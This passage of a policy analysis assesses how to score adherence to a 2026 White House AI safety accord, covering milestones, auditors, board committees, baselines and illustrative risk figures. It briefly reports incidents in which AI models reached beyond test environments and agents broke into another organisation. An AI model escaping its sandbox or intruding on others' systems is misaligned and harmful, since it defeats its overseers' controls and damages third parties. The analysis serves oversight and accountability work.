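| Lobbying | Signatories support laws that build on the text | Signatories cite the text as a reason not to legislate |

The first row is often the most informative, because raising a requirement that everyone already exceeds requires little of signatories. If they refuse even that, they are unlikely to accept a harder change later. Under the Montreal Protocol, most rich countries were phasing out the chemicals faster than the rules required, and within three years of adopting the protocol, governments had moved from a 50% cut to a full phase-out. Revision dates are weaker evidence, since the Paris Agreement sets them and most governments missed them.

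A government can make easy commitments more likely to lead to stricter ones by giving them an end date and publishing a draft law to replace them. Signatories would then have to agree on something stricter before that date or face the law. The 2023 White House commitments were instead meant to last until regulation replaced them, so a company that preferred the easy promises had a reason to hope regulation would be slow.

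## A worked assessment of the 2026 White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contained no deadlines when six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. The companies accepted their first target dates on 3 December, the earliest being the end of that month, so nobody could score their adherence in early December. But an assessor could already work out how little a perfect score would require, and could still collect evidence of what the companies were doing before they signed.

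### The promises and their dates

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord along with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company should:

1. run robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
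2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the teams and auditors, and to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

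The four layers may not be promises. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt them. Nobody can prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only in the agreement to hold meetings.

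But the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a promise in ordinary English, so it is reasonable to score the four layers as commitments. It is harder to tell when a company has kept them. The Cato Institute calls the companies' responsibilities explicit and clear, yet asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

Reuters lists five milestones from the White House statement on the December meeting. The table pairs each one with the least a company could do to meet it.

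| Date | Milestone | The least that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Give existing safety staff a new team name |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for an audit that starts later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls | Publish a timetable with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Write down what the company already does |
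| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Hold one short meeting, or try to |

A company could do everything in the last column without handling any model differently.

The controls matter most, but they may not have a deadline. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully. By 31 December the companies have to produce only "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls. The standards due a month later could mean that working controls must meet some minimum by then, or only that each company must have written the minimum down.

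An assessor should take the promises from the September text and the dates from the December statement, because their wording differs. In September the companies promised to monitor capabilities as well as alignment, but the December milestone mentions only alignment. The description of the auditor's job also changed, from assessing whether the controls work to monitoring "model safety". The White House may just have summarised loosely. But an auditor who took the December wording literally could examine the models themselves and might find dangers that the controls weren't designed to catch.

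### What a perfect score would leave open

Scoring six companies on five milestones produces 30 yes-or-no items. Suppose every company meets all five, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the four layers works in practice. Scoring each company on those layers adds 24 items, all unknown, so adherence could be anywhere from 56% (30 of 54) to 100%. The White House could still truthfully announce that the companies had met every milestone.

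The scorer also must decide which companies the items cover. xAI signed in September, but Reuters lists SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting, so the scorer needs to know which company's board will supply the committee. The accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models. If Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has no model that qualifies, marking its items as met by default would repeat the error that gave Palantir full marks for watermarking.

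A good audit result could also mean little. The accord's auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", a compliance review that weak controls could pass. Each company can also choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage because it avoids the pitfalls of government licensing, but the Gujarat experiment is a reason to worry about letting companies choose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a pass at one company may be worth much less than a pass at another.

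To tell real implementation from paperwork, an assessor would want a list of the internal team's and the auditor's findings and what the company did about each one. Outlook India notes that the accord creates no government penalty for failing to fix a problem the auditor identified. A company could hire an auditor on time and then fix only two of the 20 problems the auditor reports.

### How much each company would have to change

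The newsletter AI Central argues that every signatory already operates all four layers, since every frontier developer has safety teams, commissions outside evaluations and has some board oversight of AI. If so, the accord's depth is close to zero.

This is probably right about safety teams, but it treats outside model evaluations and the accord's audits as the same kind of work. An evaluation tests what a model can do, while the auditor has to test whether the company's controls work, which means looking at logs, alerts and staff decisions. A company could have commissioned many model evaluations without ever letting an outsider do this.

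Published frameworks don't support the claim about internal checks either. In the SaferAI study, seven of 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The five that scored above zero are too few to confirm the claim for all six signatories. The frameworks may leave out real practices, but critics need evidence from inside the companies before they can say the promise of an internal team changes nothing.

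The table gives a rough estimate for each company. The ratings are judgements from public evidence, most of it older than the accord.

| Company | Position before the accord | Probable depth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had committed to compliance reviews; relied largely on one layer of defence and reviewed only a sample of test transcripts | Low for the auditor, moderate for the controls |
| OpenAI | Had committed to independent evaluators and had a Safety and Security Committee; left its monitors off the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack | Low for the auditor and committee, moderate for the controls and internal team |
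| Google | Had outside testing and internal councils, but removed the councils' names from its framework in 2025 | Low to moderate |
| Meta | Had outside testing by the end of 2024; has since disclosed a testing incident | Moderate |
| xAI | Dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards in 2025 and released Grok 4 without a model card | High, especially for the auditor |
| Nvidia | Mainly a chip maker, and outside the Future of Life Institute's grading | Unknown |

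Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to fix the weaknesses in the table before September, so the accord may require less change from them than their failures earlier in the year suggest. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that both had already committed to having independent evaluators. For these two companies, it is hardest to predict whether an internal team will have the power to stop work.

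AI Central also says that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded that September, when several were calling for binding federal oversight. This is weaker evidence of a high baseline than it looks, because those demands don't show what the companies would have done without the accord. A company can sincerely want a law that binds everybody and still be unwilling to take on the burden alone.

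### Why defenders expect more than paperwork

Some reasons for optimism concern incentives the accord creates indirectly. The Cato Institute expects outside audits to find flaws in a company's processes before anyone is harmed. If something does go wrong, the records would help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. A director who has received a written warning about a model has good reason to make sure someone deals with it, even if the accord itself carries no penalty.

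Trump's endorsement may also have removed a political obstacle to independent evaluation. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review models, because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House might have hesitated to give such groups a larger role. It can now cite a document, signed by the president, that recommends independent evaluators.

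Public opinion adds some pressure too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Outlook India, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that visibly broke it might lose the support of customers, investors or voters. This pressure works much better for things people can see, such as whether a company hired an auditor, than for how many test runs its monitors cover.

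The signatories made fairly modest claims. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the accord "a start". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI has "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of the accord, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

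These are plausible reasons to expect some change, particularly at companies with little outside scrutiny. None is yet evidence that a company has changed.

### Other reasons for the same changes

Suppose all six companies have much better controls by the middle of 2027. The accord would have to share the credit with several other causes:

- **A separate review framework.** In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* reports that they finished it on schedule by 1 August and that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.
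- **Investigations and lawsuits.** AI Central describes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclose and contain incidents, which had been running for weeks when the FTC confirmed it on 30 September. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.
- **The incidents themselves.** A company whose agents have broken into another organisation has reason to improve its controls whatever it has signed.

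Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models but did not sign, could serve as a comparison group. If their monitoring expands as much as the signatories' does, the accord probably wasn't the main cause of the signatories' expansion. The comparison would not account for any influence the accord had on Amazon and Microsoft, such as customers starting to expect the same audits from everyone.

Some of the promised actions are easier to trace to the accord than others. A company responding to an investigation would probably tighten its controls but might not create a new board committee by the end of January. If several companies create one within days of the deadline, the December meeting probably affected the timing. Tighter controls have more possible causes besides the accord than any other promised action, so assessors will need internal documents to establish why managers approved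 them.

### From the four layers to a lower risk

The promise to keep models out of other people's systems has the clearest connection to known dangers. Infosecurity Magazine links it to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company that starts checking isolation before every test would remove a known cause of such incidents.

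The internal team, the auditor and the board committee lower risk only if they improve the controls or stop something dangerous, so how much power they have matters a great deal. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. A team with the power to halt the tests might have helped, but a team that could only report its concerns might have been no more effective than the staff who had already complained.

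The four layers also do not set a level of risk at which a company must delay or withdraw a model. The critic in Homeland Security Newswire considers this kind of gap the most important, because the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing new capabilities.

The next table brings the five checks together, with one row for each promise.

| Promise | Evidence of adherence | Signs of box-ticking | Baseline | Additional change | Link to risk | Unknown |
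|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap, standards, then logs of controls running | Standards describe current practice; tests are exempt | Some controls at most companies, with gaps in testing | Potentially large, but with many rival causes | Direct | Share of runs that monitors covered before signing |
| Internal team | Named leader, budget, power to stop work | Existing staff under a new name, checking their own work | Safety teams common; internal audit often absent from frameworks | Moderate where the team gains real authority | Through problems fixed | How often managers acted on past warnings |
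| External auditor | Contract, scope, list of access granted | Contract without an audit; documents only | Strongest at Anthropic and OpenAI | Small at those two, larger at xAI | Through problems found and fixed | Who the auditors are and what they may publish |
| Board committee | Members, powers, minutes | One meeting with a slide presentation | OpenAI had a safety committee; others less clear | Small to moderate | Weak unless it can delay a release | Members' independence and expertise |
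| Regular meetings | Dates and published standards | Meetings that produce no standard | Industry forums already existed | Probably small | Depends on the standards | Whether standards will exceed current practice |

### Two hypothetical outcomes with 100% adherence

Because nobody has defined "robust", companies could fully comply with the accord in very different ways. In the **paperwork outcome**, each company writes standards that describe what it already does, and the auditor confirms that the company meets them. In the **working-controls outcome**, each company extends its monitoring to all training and testing, and the internal team can stop a run. The table applies the three-factor calculation to both outcomes, using invented figures.

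| | Paperwork outcome | Working-controls outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the practice that would have existed anyway | 90–100% | 40–70% |
| Additionality | 0–10% | 30–60% |
| Share of risk that the full practice removes | 5–15% | 10–30% |
| Risk reduction due to the accord | 0–1.5% | 3–18% |

The low end of each result is the product of the two low estimates (0.30 × 0.10 = 3%), and the high end is the product of the two high estimates (0.60 × 0.30 = 18%). If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the true figure is more likely to be toward the middle of the range than near either end.

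On these figures, even the least effective working controls reduce risk twice as much as the most effective paperwork, though both would be reported as full adherence.

The advantage depends on the accord having caused the change. If the FTC investigation and the summer's incidents would have led the companies to introduce nearly all the same controls without the accord, additionality might be only 5–10%, which would reduce the accord's contribution to between 0.5% and 3%. The public would be just as well protected, but a government would have less reason to rely on another voluntary accord.

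These results cover only the six signatories. If those companies account for 70–90% of the total risk from frontier models, the working-controls outcome reduces the total by about 2–16%. The Cato Institute raises the case of a new developer that declines to follow the accord. As companies outside the accord become more capable, the signatories' share of the risk will shrink, and so will the accord's effect on the total.

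### Records to request now

The best evidence about the baseline is also the easiest to lose. Staff leave, companies overwrite logs, and a new set of standards can make an old practice hard to reconstruct. An assessor should ask each company to preserve these records:

1. A list of the controls in operation, with the share of training, testing and deployment that each one covered.
2. The budget and staffing of every team that checked those controls, and the names of people who could stop a run or a release.
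3. Contracts and draft contracts with outside evaluators, including what the evaluators could see and publish.
4. The powers, membership and minutes of any board committee that dealt with AI safety.
5. Budgets and plans for new controls, with approval dates and the reasons that managers gave.
6. Alerts, staff warnings and near misses, including those that somebody dismissed.

The records should describe practices on at least two dates, 28 September (the day before the signing) and the end of May (before the Hugging Face attack and before Trump ordered the separate review framework). Comparing the two would show how fast practices were changing without the accord.

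Companies will be reluctant to publish much of this, but they could instead give sealed copies to their auditors, who would open them when somebody assesses the accord. The government could request this through the Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* describes the Force as coordinating federal work on AI. Adding the request to the December milestones would take almost no effort.

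### What would change the verdict

Based on the evidence available in early December, something close to the paperwork outcome looks more likely at most of the companies. The milestones require little, Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar promises about outside evaluators, and factors other than the accord could well explain the controls. xAI is the most likely exception, because even a basic outside audit could be a real change there. Confidence in this judgement should be low because hardly any of the evidence comes from inside the companies.

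This assessment would be more favourable if internal records showed that managers expanded monitoring because of the accord, or if an auditor found a serious weakness, had enough access to check the repair, and reported that it worked. A roadmap with firm dates in early 2027 for covering every test environment would also help, provided the company met them.

The verdict should become less favourable if budgets show that the companies had approved the same controls before September, if auditors saw only documents, or if a company lowers its minimum standards after failing to meet them. A single new incident would not settle the matter. But if a model broke out of an unmonitored test in 2027 at a company with a perfect adherence score, the accord would have failed to prevent a kind of accident it specifically mentions.
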